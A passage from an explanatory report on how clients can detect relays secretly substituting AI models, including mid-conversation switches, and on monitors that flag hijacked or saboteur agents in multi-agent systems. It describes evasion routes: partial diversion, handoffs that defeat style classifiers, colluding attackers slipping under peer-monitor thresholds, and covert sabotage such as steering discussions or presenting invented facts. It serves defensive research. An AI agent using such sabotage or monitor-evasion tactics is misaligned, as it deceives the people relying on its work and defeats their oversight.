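| KBF | Answers to obscure factual questions | Access to the genuine model | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | All 155 complete swaps | 0 of 16 |
| IRIS | "Random" numbers and strings | Access to the genuine model and likely substitutes | 80 requests | 85% on average when 30% of requests are diverted, excluding the hardest pairs | 1.7% |
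| API-TAIL | Answers that the genuine model would be unlikely to write | The genuine model's weights | 200 requests | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when 10% are diverted | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest endpoints |

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of what a model knows to help identify it. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. For some facts in between, a model gives the same answer every time but other models give different ones. Even a wrong answer can help identify the genuine model, for example if it always gives the same incorrect length for a minor river.

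To set up the test, the client has the genuine model propose numerical facts and keeps those that the model repeats consistently. It then asks about them again to measure how often the model's answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed on 1.3% of 224 questions. To allow for chance, KBF assumes the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, and flags an endpoint only if its disagreements clearly exceed that. One relay passed after disagreeing with the reference on 5.4% of the questions, while another failed after disagreeing on 43.8%.

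KBF also stayed accurate when hosting varied. Fang and colleagues gave five models six combinations of instructions, temperature and added documents. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials, while IRIS raised 6, LLMmap 19 and Model Equality Testing 29. KBF detected all 60 substitutions, while IRIS missed 12. Counting the 16 trials in the table and 28 more on a larger set of models, KBF raised no false alarms in 74 honest trials. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, and many of the trials reused the same models.

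KBF is weaker when the relay diverts only some requests to a different model. Even after two rounds of questions, the smallest diverted share that KBF could detect 95% of the time ranged from 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A relay that diverted 5% would probably go undetected.

In a survey of real relays, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, and six of those seven were selling Claude models. One or two flags would have been normal even if all 28 had served the models they advertised. A comparison of price tiers is more suggestive. Seven relays offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged the lower-priced endpoint at five of them but the higher-priced one at only one. Cheaper hosting could explain some of the difference, so this does not prove that the relays had switched models.

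*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. A model asked for random digits picks some digits and sequences more often than others, and these differ between models. The client trains a classifier on answers from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, then counts how many of the endpoint's answers don't look like the genuine model's.

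IRIS typically needed about 8 requests to tell a partly diverted set of answers from an honest one 95% of the time when the relay diverted 40% of requests, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. The number of requests doubled each time the share halved, but this pattern depends on the substitute giving some answers that the genuine model almost never gives. If their answers overlap heavily, halving the share can quadruple the number of requests. These figures come from comparing paired sets, which is easier than judging one endpoint with a fixed limit on false alarms. The practical version of the test used 80 requests to detect a 30% diversion, and its 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too similar to separate well.

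IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same open model. Its developers attribute this to real differences in precision and software. For a credit company that only wants to know whether another model is answering, those 14 results would be false alarms.

API-TAIL uses the genuine model to score each answer. A model assigns a probability to every token, and a token's "surprise" is the negative logarithm of that probability. The score of an answer is

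*z* = (total surprise − surprise the model would expect) / typical variation

If the expected total surprise of an answer under the model is 40, with a typical variation of 5, an answer with a total surprise of 60 scores 4. API-TAIL counts the answers that score above 3.

Before counting odd answers, the client finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch. This removes most of the shift that an honest host's settings tend to cause across all the answers, while diverted answers still stand out individually. The client then compares the count with the highest that honest use would normally produce. Across 16 to 19 hosting configurations, that limit was between 5 and 8 odd answers in 200.

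The false-alarm rate was 0.7% or lower at 23 of the 26 honest endpoints, but Mei and colleagues left out hosts that compressed the model heavily, added instructions or ignored the requested temperature. The test tolerates only the kinds of hosting that the client thought to include, so one host that openly added its own instructions would have failed 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones.

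Closely related models remain hard to tell apart. When the previous version of a Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform, stood in for the current one, API-TAIL's detection rate on long answers never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted to the substitute. When the same substitute ran at another company, the rate was 93% with only 10% of requests diverted. How a substitute is hosted can therefore matter as much as which model it is. API-TAIL also needs the model's weights, so an ordinary client can't use it to check closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

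Comparisons between these tests need some caution, because each test's developers chose the conditions and their own method performed best. IRIS had a false-alarm rate of 1.7% in its developers' experiments, but Fang and colleagues found false alarms in 4 of 16 trials.

### Which tool does the model choose?

Tests that analyse sentences don't work on agent services that return only a structured tool call, such as the name of a calendar function and a date. AgentProv uses the agent's choice of tool instead.

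The client offers the model several tools that do the same job and gives it a request that doesn't favor any of them. For example, it might ask the model to schedule a meeting and supply three calendar tools from different companies. Models differ in how often they choose each tool. One model might choose a particular company's tool 70% of the time, and another 40%. The client shuffles the order of the tools and keeps their descriptions similar in length and structure, so that neither influences the choice. It repeats this 50 times for each of 20 tasks, for a total of 1,000 requests.

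AgentProv then compares how often the endpoint and the reference chose each tool. If the reference's shares for one task are 70%, 20% and 10% and the endpoint's are 40%, 50% and 10%, the squared differences add up to 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.18. The client combines the results for all 20 tasks and uses a permutation test, which shuffles answers only within each task, to decide whether the total is too large to be chance.

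Wang and colleagues compared 36 open models with one another. AgentProv told all 630 pairs apart and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well on both counts, so this experiment doesn't show an advantage for tool choices. The advantage appeared when the researchers changed the standing instructions, after which AgentProv wrongly flagged 1 of 15 honest cases and Model Equality Testing flagged 10. But 15 cases are too few to establish that AgentProv's false-alarm rate is low, and the true rate could be as high as about 28%.

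The method also worked on closed models. It distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models, and accepted all nine when the researchers bought access to them through OpenRouter. In a test of 12 models, replacing the tools' names with random ones left the results unchanged, so the method didn't depend on familiar product names.

Results from nine open models hosted by other companies are harder to interpret, because nobody outside those companies knows which models were running. AgentProv accepted seven of the nine, while Model Equality Testing accepted only one. Token counts suggested hidden instructions at five of the nine, and AgentProv accepted four of those, which fits the idea that it ignores harmless changes. But some of the seven it accepted could be substitutions it missed.

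In smaller tests, AgentProv still separated 99.8% of the pairs with 10 tasks and 500 requests, but it separated 66% with 20 tasks and 100 requests. Wang and colleagues estimate that the full test costs well under a dollar at typical prices.

AgentProv's main weakness is partial substitution. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, AgentProv no longer detected the swap once half of the requests went to the genuine model. When GPT-5.4-mini stood in for GPT-5.4, it failed even with the cheaper model handling 60% of requests. Wang and colleagues argue that having to send so many requests to the genuine model limits what a dishonest provider can gain. The substitution could still matter to the credit company if a cheaper model were writing half of its supplier reports.

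### Repairs after a failed tool call

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies a model by how it recovers from an error. The client tells the agent to copy an awkward string, such as one containing an invisible character, into a field of a tool that accepts only strictly formatted input. Some models copy the string correctly, while others make a malformed call, which the tool rejects with an error message, and then try to fix the call.

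Whether the first call fails depends partly on how the model splits text into tokens, which differs between model families. If two sizes of the same model split text identically, a client can tell them apart by how they try to repair the call, but not by whether the first call fails. After the same error, Llama 3 8B often cut the string short, failed again and got stuck, while Llama 3 70B was more likely to rewrite the problem character in an accepted form and succeed.

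AgentTrace records how often each candidate model moves from one kind of repair to another. It then calculates how probable the observed sequence of repairs would be for each candidate and chooses the best fit. Suppose that, after a certain error, the larger model rewrites the character 60% of the time and the smaller one 20%. One rewrite triples the odds that the larger model is responding rather than the smaller one, and a second rewrite on a separate test string raises them to nine times their original value.

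The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Mistral 7B. The substitutes had instructions to claim that they were GPT-4o. Accuracy depended on the number of test strings:

| Test strings | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 86.5% |
| 10 | 92.8% |
| 50 | 96.0% |

A random guess would be right 16.7% of the time. Using only the outcome of the first call gave 66.8% accuracy, about what one would expect from always identifying the model family but guessing between the two sizes of Llama and of Qwen. The order of the repairs mattered. Counting them without regard to order gave 77.0%.

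For a client that was promised GPT-4o, overall accuracy matters less than how often the test rejects the real model or accepts a substitute. With 50 strings, AgentTrace misidentified the real GPT-4o in 2% of trials. Its other scores imply that it almost never mistook any of the five substitutes for GPT-4o. All six models are now old, however, and newer ones may make fewer formatting errors, leaving less evidence to identify them by.

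The method also requires a tool that rejects bad input and returns a helpful error message. If the software ends the session after one failure, the client never sees a repair.

### What a closed list of candidates hides

AgentTrace always chooses one of its six candidates, so if a relay used a seventh model, AgentTrace would misidentify it as one of the six, possibly GPT-4o. The 96.0% accuracy applies only when the true model is among the six, and a client investigating a suspicious relay has no way of knowing whether it is.

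The same problem affects real surveys. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, the two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, but not closely. Their distances from its library entry were 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 service was 13.1 from its own entry. The endpoints may have been running a model that the library didn't contain, with GLM-4-9B as the nearest entry. The evidence that they weren't behaving like GPT-5 is therefore stronger than the evidence about which model they were running.

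Customised models cause further confusion. *CertClaim* points out that an authorised variant of the advertised model may look more like another model on the list, while an unauthorised offshoot may look most like the advertised one.

Model Equality Testing, KBF and AgentProv don't need a list of known models because they test only whether the endpoint matches the reference. They can detect an unlisted model but can't name it. IRIS can report an unknown substitute, and its average detection rate fell only from 85% to 78% when the substitute was left out of its training data.

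### Who can use these tests?

The credit company could use most of them on its relay, because it controls the agent's tools and can send the model any question it likes. The manufacturer is in a weaker position because A2A hides the credit company's tool calls and error messages, which AgentProv and AgentTrace need to observe. The manufacturer could send obscure questions or requests for random numbers, but an agent built to check suppliers might refuse to answer. It also has no reference to compare the answers with, since the credit company may never have said which model it uses.

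The manufacturer could still compare the agent's answers with earlier ones from the same endpoint, which Gao and colleagues note can serve as the reference. It might have the agent assess the same invented suppliers in March and again in June, then test whether the two sets of reports differ. A difference could come from a new model, new instructions or an updated company register, and the test would not show which.

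A match would not prove that the same model is responding either. Dishonest providers can imitate fingerprints, and Tian shows that some tests fail in long conversations. Repeating the comparison would also be expensive if the credit company charged for each report, because a test like Gao and colleagues' needs about 250 answers each time.

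## Can a change of model in the middle of a conversation be noticed?

A client can't find out which model is answering an ongoing conversation by running a test that opens a new one. An agent may exchange dozens of messages with its model during a single task, and a relay can choose a different model for each reply. Tian's *Contagious Fingerprints* studies a setting in which the client resends the whole conversation with every request. Later replies therefore cost more, which gives a dishonest relay a reason to start with the advertised model and switch to a cheaper one.

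Detection methods can miss a change of model in the middle of a conversation, or report one that didn't happen. A model that continues another model's conversation picks up its style, so classifiers that recognise models by their writing miss many substitutes. A long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers, so tests that compare them with answers from fresh conversations wrongly flag relays that are still using the genuine model.

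### A substitute picks up the earlier model's style

Tian took opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and extended each one into an eight-turn conversation. The user's later messages came from a script, so they were the same whichever model answered. In some conversations, the advertised model wrote the first four replies and a substitute wrote the rest. Tian then used a classifier trained on the writing of 11 models to test whether the advertised model had written the fifth reply. Tian set the classifier to flag 5% of the advertised model's own replies, but in practice it flagged 6% to 10%.

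| Advertised model | Substitute | Flagged in its own conversation | Flagged after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

When Haiku took over from Sonnet, the share of substitute replies that the classifier missed rose from 13% to 46%. The classifier's performance dropped much less when the advertised model was GPT-6.1 Sol. But a simpler classifier, based mainly on counts of words and short strings of characters, did clearly worse after a handoff from either model.

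Retraining the classifier on conversations in which the model had changed partway through helped only partly. Detection rose from 72% to 83% for DeepSeek and from 54% to 62% for Haiku, but it stayed at 55% for a substitute that was missing from the training data. To benefit from retraining, a client would therefore have to guess in advance which model a relay might switch to.

### Style or content?

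The substitute might resemble the earlier model because it imitates that model's style, or because it is discussing the same content. To separate the two, Tian measured how far a handoff moved the classifier's score,

score = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

where *P* is the probability the classifier gives to the advertised model having written the reply. Taking over a conversation raised the substitute's score by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 680. A reply with odds of 1 to 10,000 would move to about 1 to 15.

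Tian then kept the user's fifth message the same and had models rewrite the four earlier replies before the substitute answered. When another model restated them in its own words, the shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model did the restating. This suggests that wording matters, although a restatement can also lose content. Restating the replies in the substitute's style reduced the shift by 3.6 for open models, but a model might simply respond differently to text that resembles its own.

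The most informative version rewrote the same content in the style of a third model. The substitute's reply then moved towards the third model by 2.0. Neither the content nor the substitute's preference for its own writing would explain that.

Two people compared 100 of the rewritten replies with the originals and estimated that between 6% and 18% of all the rewrites had lost something important. Leaving out the short rewrites, which were the most likely to have lost content, reduced the effect of the third model's style to 1.1 but didn't remove it. Tian also planned an experiment to vary style and content independently, but abandoned it because the editing models failed to reproduce the styles they were given. The evidence for an effect of style therefore comes mainly from the third-model result.

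The substitutes seldom copied passages from the earlier replies, and masking the copied passages made no difference. The shift was still present six turns after the handoff.

Imitation of this kind is common in language models. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open models generally adapt to the style of the preceding text, in many cases more strongly than people do.

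A substitute that sounds like the earlier model may still process the conversation differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and each other's answers. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Someone who could see a model's token probabilities might be able to use this difference to detect a handoff, but a relay's client usually sees only text.

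### Long conversations change honest models too

Questions that ask for a random choice, like those in IRIS, avoid the problem of imitation. Tian branched off from each conversation at the fifth turn and asked for a coin flip, a digit, an integer and a ten-digit string. From the answers, Tian could detect every substitute, including those that had just taken over from the advertised model.

The same test also flagged models that had not been swapped. Tian had set its threshold using fresh conversations, and in long ones it flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 28% of the time, Claude Haiku 34%, MiniMax M3 53% and Gemma 27B every time. Five of the nine models tested had false-alarm rates above 15%. In a fresh conversation, for example, 94% of Gemma's "random" digits were 3, while in a long one 77% were 7, so a client comparing the two sets of answers would mistake them for the output of two different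 models.

Model Equality Testing did worse. With references from fresh conversations, it rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the model. KBF did much better. Tian's reduced version of KBF, using KBF's own rule for allowing for chance, flagged 3% of long conversations with the genuine model and 97% of those with a substitute. Tian couldn't run the test on OLMo because that model was consistent on only six obscure facts.

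### A reference with the same history

Both errors arise because a reply depends on the conversation before it, while the reference doesn't. Tian's own test, LINEUP, gets its references from the genuine model by replaying the same conversation. If the credit company suspected its relay, it could check a reply as follows:

1. Its software sends the whole conversation up to that point, including the relay's earlier replies, to the genuine model's official service. It does this four times and collects four reference replies.
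2. A classifier scores all five replies for how much they resemble the advertised model's writing.
3. The software turns the position of the relay's reply into a rank value between 0 and 1.

If no scores are tied, the rank value is

*u* = (number of references that score lower than the relay's reply + *V*) / 5

where *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay's reply scores below all four references, *u* lies between 0 and 0.2. If it beats them all, *u* lies between 0.8 and 1.

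When the relay is honest, all five replies come from the same model, with the same history and settings. The relay's reply is then equally likely to take any of the five places, and *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds whatever classifier the company uses, so a poor one won't cause extra false alarms, though it will miss substitutes.

The company repeats the check on three more turns and combines the results with a formula that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1925:

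*F* = −2 × (ln *u*₁ + ln *u*₂ + ln *u*₃ + ln *u*₄)

Low rank values produce a large *F*. With an honest relay, *F* exceeds 15.5 in only 5% of four-turn conversations, so the test flags any four-turn conversation with an *F* above that.

| Rank value on every turn | *F* | Chance that an honest relay scores at least this high | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.4 | 2% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 29% | No |

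One turn is weak evidence because an honest reply has a one-in-five chance of coming last among five. Even if a substitute's reply always came last, its rank value would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and would fall below the 5% limit only a quarter of the time, so one turn can detect at most 25% of substitutes. For a substitute that always comes last, the detection rate would rise to about 55% with two turns and 96% with four. The company could instead collect more references for one turn, but it would need at least 19 to make certain detection possible, compared with 16 in total for four turns.

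### How well LINEUP works

Tian tested LINEUP with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the advertised models and three substitutes for each, checking four turns per conversation. LINEUP flagged 5.6% of the 160 conversations with no substitute, close to the 5% it is designed for, and 81% of the 240 with one. The detection rate ranged from 57% to 97% across the six pairs of models. Each conversation took 16 calls to the official service, which cost about $0.45 in total for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

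One flagged conversation is poor grounds for accusing a relay, because if the relay switched models in 1% of its conversations, only about one alarm in eight would be real. The share of conversations flagged is stronger evidence. If the credit company checked 100 conversations and LINEUP flagged 30, chance would not plausibly explain the result.

Much of the improvement comes from having a suitable reference, and less from the ranking. When Tian set an ordinary classifier's threshold using honest conversations from the same time and with the same settings, the classifier detected 77% of the substitutes, compared with 82% for LINEUP on the same conversations. The gap was wider with the simpler classifier, at 55% compared with 75% for LINEUP. But clients rarely have conversations they know to be honest, and LINEUP doesn't need them.

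A variant that compares replies on many features at once, instead of reducing each reply to one score, detected every substitute with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Tian added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating on new conversations.

LINEUP is less sensitive if a relay uses a substitute for only some of the later replies. In tests on open models with eight references per turn, it detected the substitution within eight turns in about 79% of conversations when each reply had a 50% chance of being replaced, and in about 35% when the chance was 25%.

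The test also requires the client to have access to the genuine model and to use the same temperature, instructions and reasoning effort as the relay. Small mismatches may not matter much for the classifier-based version. On open models, changing the temperature, adding instructions or compressing the weights led it to flag 0% to 14% of honest conversations, compared with 5% to 7% with no change. But a version that scored replies by their exact probability under the model flagged every conversation with a different temperature.

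Tian also recommends collecting the references at the same time as the relay's replies, because providers update their models. In an earlier run, with a gap of two to four days between the two, LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. This is weak evidence that the delay mattered, since a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would flag three or more of 24 honest conversations about 12% of the time. Collecting both at once is still sensible, because an update between them would break the comparison.

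### From chats to agents that use tools

Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary chat, while the credit company's agent searches registers and opens files. Tian ran one small trial with instructions like those agents receive, including definitions of five tools. LINEUP flagged 3% to 6% of honest conversations and detected 81% to 93% of the substitutes. However, Tian never ran the tools, and only 1% of the replies included an attempt to call one. The trial therefore shows that long instructions don't break the test, but it gives little evidence of how the test would perform on an agent that is using tools.

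LINEUP's false-alarm rate should carry over to agents, because the argument for it applies to any kind of reply. Its detection rate may be lower, because the classifiers were trained on prose and a tool call may contain only a function's name and a date. An agent's history is also harder to reproduce, since it includes every tool result and, in many agents, summaries that replace older messages. Long tasks would also cost more, because each reference call resends the whole history.

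Studies of honest model switching suggest that a new model picks up the previous model's habits of action as well as its style. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of related shopping, travel and web-search tasks and changed the model partway through each series. In one example, the small Qwen3.5-4B normally typed short product searches and bought the wrong item. When it inherited the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed searches and bought the right one.

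Choi and colleagues measured each habit with

shift = (habit after the switch − the new model's usual habit) / (the old model's habit − the new model's usual habit)

A shift of 0 means the new model behaves as usual, and 1 means it matches the model it replaced. Suppose the old model uses nine words per search and the new one usually uses three. If the new one uses seven after the switch, its shift is (7 − 3) / (9 − 3), or about 0.67. Shifts towards the old model were common in shopping and travel planning, whether the new model was stronger or weaker. They were smaller in web search, where long documents filled the history and the software summarised older material.

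A test that identifies a model by its actions might therefore fail after a handoff in the same way as one that identifies it by its writing. Nobody has yet measured this with a detector. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, which identifies the model behind a coding agent by how it handles three small jobs, each in two versions. In one version of a bug fix, for example, the first test run fails for a temporary reason, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again or looks for the cause. It named the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of trials, depending on the software the agent ran in. But every job started in a fresh session with one model throughout, and the paper leaves switches during a task to future work. AgentProv, the tool-choice test from Wang and colleagues, also uses fresh requests.

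### Would the work itself give the switch away?

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied model switches in coding agents that ran commands and edited files to complete 500 software repair tasks. In one arrangement, a strong model started each task and a cheaper one took over, with the full record of the work so far and no message announcing the change. The table gives averages over seven switching points, counting only tasks in which a switch took place.

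| Models | Measure | Strong model alone | Switch to cheaper model | Cheaper model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5 | Tasks solved | 75.8% | 65.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5 | Steps per task | 35 | 58 | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna | Tasks solved | 85.8% | 81.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna | Steps per task | 18 | 16 | 13 |

The cheaper models did better when they had a strong model's work to build on, which makes the switch harder to notice from the results. To reliably detect the drop from 85.8% to 81.0%, a client would have to grade roughly 900 tasks from before the change and 900 from after it. The number of steps is a clearer sign for the Claude pair, but it barely changes for the GPT pair. Both measures are averages, and task difficulty varies too much for either to reveal a switch in a single task.

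Quality can also rise after a switch. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They tried all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on two benchmarks. The switch made a statistically significant difference for 16 pairs on one benchmark and 18 on the other, when chance would produce about four. On a test of following instructions, the effect ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13.

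A simple sum predicted about 70% of the variation between pairs:

effect of the switch = overall average + influence of the first model + susceptibility of the second

Tian found that the same kind of sum explained 62% of the variation in how far substitutes moved towards the earlier model's style. Some models evidently shift less than others, so a detector's results for one pair of models are a poor guide to its results for another. History can also affect a single model unevenly. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, editing only the model's earlier replies, and found that the edits did not change later performance uniformly.

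Khraishi and colleagues point out that honest services also change models mid-session, because of upgrades, automatic routing or a fallback when one provider fails. A correct alarm might therefore mean only that the credit company's relay had an outage. They recommend recording which model wrote each turn. An honest relay could then explain the change, although the client would still have to trust the relay's record.

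### What the manufacturer can check

The credit company could use LINEUP on its relay, because it holds the full conversation between its agent and the model. The manufacturer has never seen that conversation, so it can't replay it.

A method that compares conversations suits the manufacturer better. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same instructions. The classifier needs no access to the genuine model and no earlier training on that agent. Given one pair of conversations from the same agent and one pair from different agents, it scored the matching pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 conversations from each agent, the figure rose to 94%.

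The manufacturer could use this method to compare its March and June exchanges with the credit company's agent, provided the agent holds conversations and doesn't just return a one-page report. The classifier works on whole conversations, so it is better suited to detecting a change between two tasks than a change in the middle of a single supplier check.

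## Can a monitor tell from behaviour that an agent has been hijacked?

Hijacking an agent doesn't change its underlying model, so behaviour monitors have to detect it, because tests that identify the model can't. A monitor can judge whether an agent's messages, tool calls or use of files are suspicious only if it has something to compare them with.

| The monitor compares the agent with | In the supplier check, it could notice | It would miss |
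|---|---|---|
| Its own past | An agent that stops opening suppliers' accounts | An agent that was hostile from the start |
| Its assigned task | An agent that starts sending client data elsewhere | A false report, since writing reports is the task |
| Its peers | One agent of several that calls the supplier sound | A false belief that most of the agents share |
| A list of permitted actions | A connection to an unknown address | Harm done through permitted actions |

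Each comparison can also flag honest agents. An agent may change its habits because it has a new job, and an agent that disagrees with all its peers may be right.

### Comparing agents with their peers

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes a monitor for agents that discuss a question in rounds. It represents the discussion as a graph that grows over time. Each node is one agent in one round, and each edge is a message from an agent in one round to another agent in the next. BERT, an older language model, turns every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

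A neural network then compresses the graph and tries to reconstruct the responses and the pattern of messages. It reconstructs common patterns well and unusual ones badly, so an agent whose data it reconstructs poorly gets a high anomaly score. Suppose each response were a single number, and four agents answered 10, 11, 10 and 25. The network might reconstruct these as 10, 10, 10 and 13, with errors of 0, 1, 0 and 12. GUARDIAN would remove the fourth agent from later rounds.

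The method needs no labelled examples of attacks, which is useful when an attack may be new. But Zhou and colleagues designed it to catch honest mistakes as well as planted ones, so an alarm doesn't show that anyone has hijacked the agent. The paper defines a threshold for removal, but its worked example removes whichever agent has the highest score. An operator who always followed the example would remove an agent even if every agent were honest.

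Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, look at each agent's influence on the final answer. A separate language model gives every message a value *g*. The value is 1 if the message contributed to the recipient's next response, −1 if the two contradict each other, and 0 if it had little effect. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if it gave the group's final answer and −1 if it didn't. The monitor then works backwards:

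score of agent *i* = (sum of *g* × score of recipient, over all recipients) / (number of recipients)

If an agent sends its message to two agents that each scored 1, and both reject it, its score is (−1 − 1) / 2 = −1. If one had accepted it, the score would be 0. An attacker that persuades the others gets an unusually high score, because its messages shaped the final answer.

The monitor averages each agent's scores over all the rounds and flags any agent whose average distance from the others is at least 1.5. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so the distance can't exceed 2. If one of five agents scores −1 and the other four score 0.8, the first is 1.8 away from the rest, so the monitor cuts off its messages. Attackers that work together are harder to catch. If two of the five score −1, each is only (0 + 3 × 1.8) / 4 = 1.35 away on average, and the monitor flags neither.

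Wu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with agents running on GPT-4o. On average, it identified the malicious agent 91% of the time in a group of equals and 93% in a group with reviewers, compared with 87% and 89% for an earlier monitor, G-Safeguard. The group of equals answered 89% of questions correctly without an attack, 76% under attack, and 86% under attack with the new monitor.

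These detection rates don't show how often the monitor would silence an honest agent. A lone dissenter is especially at risk, because a correct answer that every other agent rejects gets the same score as a hostile one. The calculation also starts from the final answer, so it can't stop anything an agent did before giving it.

Both methods assume that agents take turns in rounds, but many real agents start when work arrives and finish at different times. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors under both arrangements using F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real (1 is perfect). Graph-based monitors scored 0.72 when agents worked in rounds and 0.38 when they didn't. The researchers' own detector scored 0.94 with rounds and 0.93 without, but it reads activity inside the model, so a client of a closed model could not use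 it. They also note that attackers have evaded some defences that check the content of messages.

The manufacturer could compare peers without inside access by asking several credit companies about the same supplier. That would expose a single hijacked agent, but not a doctored website that misled them all.

### Tracing the damage back to its source

Removing a hijacked agent doesn't correct what the other agents have already accepted from it. *PropGuard*, by Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tries to find where the trouble began and repair everything that followed. It uses a graph of agents and rounds like GUARDIAN's, and works as follows:

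1. A small neural network reads only the agents' responses and gives each one a risk score.
2. An inspector, built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, starts from the three riskiest responses and moves through the graph one node at a time. It can read the messages, memories and tool results behind each response, and it decides where to go next and when to stop.
3. GPT-4o-mini judges whether each response the inspector collected is harmful. If so, it also decides whether the problem came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself.
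4. PropGuard treats a harmful response as a source if no earlier harmful response led to it.
5. It repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory, and then reruns the later work that depended on them.

In one example, attackers had poisoned the memories of several agents, but the three riskiest responses came from honest agents that had believed the poisoned ones. The inspector traced the messages back to every poisoned agent and one innocent agent, and the group then reached the correct answer.

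Yan and colleagues tested PropGuard and several rival defences in five attack settings, each with four ways of connecting the agents. The table gives unweighted averages over the 20 combinations.

| Defence | Agents compromised | Tasks in which the system withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 60% |
| GUARDIAN | 22% | 80% |
| G-Safeguard | 21% | 80% |
| PropGuard | 11% | 90% |

PropGuard was much less effective without access to the agents' inner workings. When it could read only their responses, the share of compromised agents rose from 18% to 34% in one prompt injection test and from 7% to 23% in a test with hostile tool results. With A2A, the manufacturer would also be limited to reading responses. The share of tasks that withstood the attack was 7 to 10 percentage points lower when PropGuard cut off the sources instead of repairing them.

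The inspector learned from simulated attacks on randomly connected agents and also worked on agents connected in three other ways, which is some evidence that it can handle unfamiliar systems. But these comparisons all involve attacks, so they don't measure how often PropGuard would rewrite the work of an honest group. Rerunning a discussion can correct the answer but can't recover a deposit that the orchestrator has already paid.

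### Agents that hide their intent

A hostile agent can do damage while appearing helpful. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied four kinds of covert sabotage: arguing for a second-best answer, steering the group towards a different question, presenting invented facts as common knowledge, and wasting time. In one group of equals, steering reduced accuracy on programming problems from 84% to 51%. Wasting time barely affected accuracy on general knowledge questions, but it made the agents process 68% more text.

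The paper's abstract reports that these attacks easily evade existing defences. Its experiments don't support that claim, because they test no existing detector. They compare only versions of the researchers' own detector, AgentXposed, that use different personality models.

AgentXposed compares each agent with its own past behaviour. A language model reads the agent's role and early messages and rates it from 1 to 10 on six traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty. It updates the ratings as the conversation continues, and if they change by more than 1 point on average across the six traits, AgentXposed questions the agent using an approach based on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method.

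The detector caught between 56% and 78% of the covert saboteurs, depending on the attack and on how the agents were connected. Time-wasters were the hardest to catch. Between 16% and 25% of the detector's alarms were false, and that share would rise if sabotage were rarer than in the test. The detector did much better on openly hostile agents, with F1 scores above 0.89 in one arrangement.

Later tests of AgentXposed had mixed results. Wu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under attack from 76% to 84% in their group of equals. In Yan and colleagues' tests, it left 43% of agents compromised on average, slightly more than with no defence. Yan's team used a version that expels suspects, so mistaken expulsions may have cancelled out the benefit. Their attacks also differed from those Xie and colleagues designed AgentXposed for.

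An agent's early behaviour is a poor baseline if the agent was hostile from its first message. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept every agent's role fixed. An honest agent whose role changed from reading accounts to negotiating a price might look like a different agent.

### Limits derived from the job

AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need*, gives each agent a list of limits based on its authorised job and checks its actions against them. It avoids judging the agent's character or opinions. It is for research computing clusters, where many users' programs share machines and storage.

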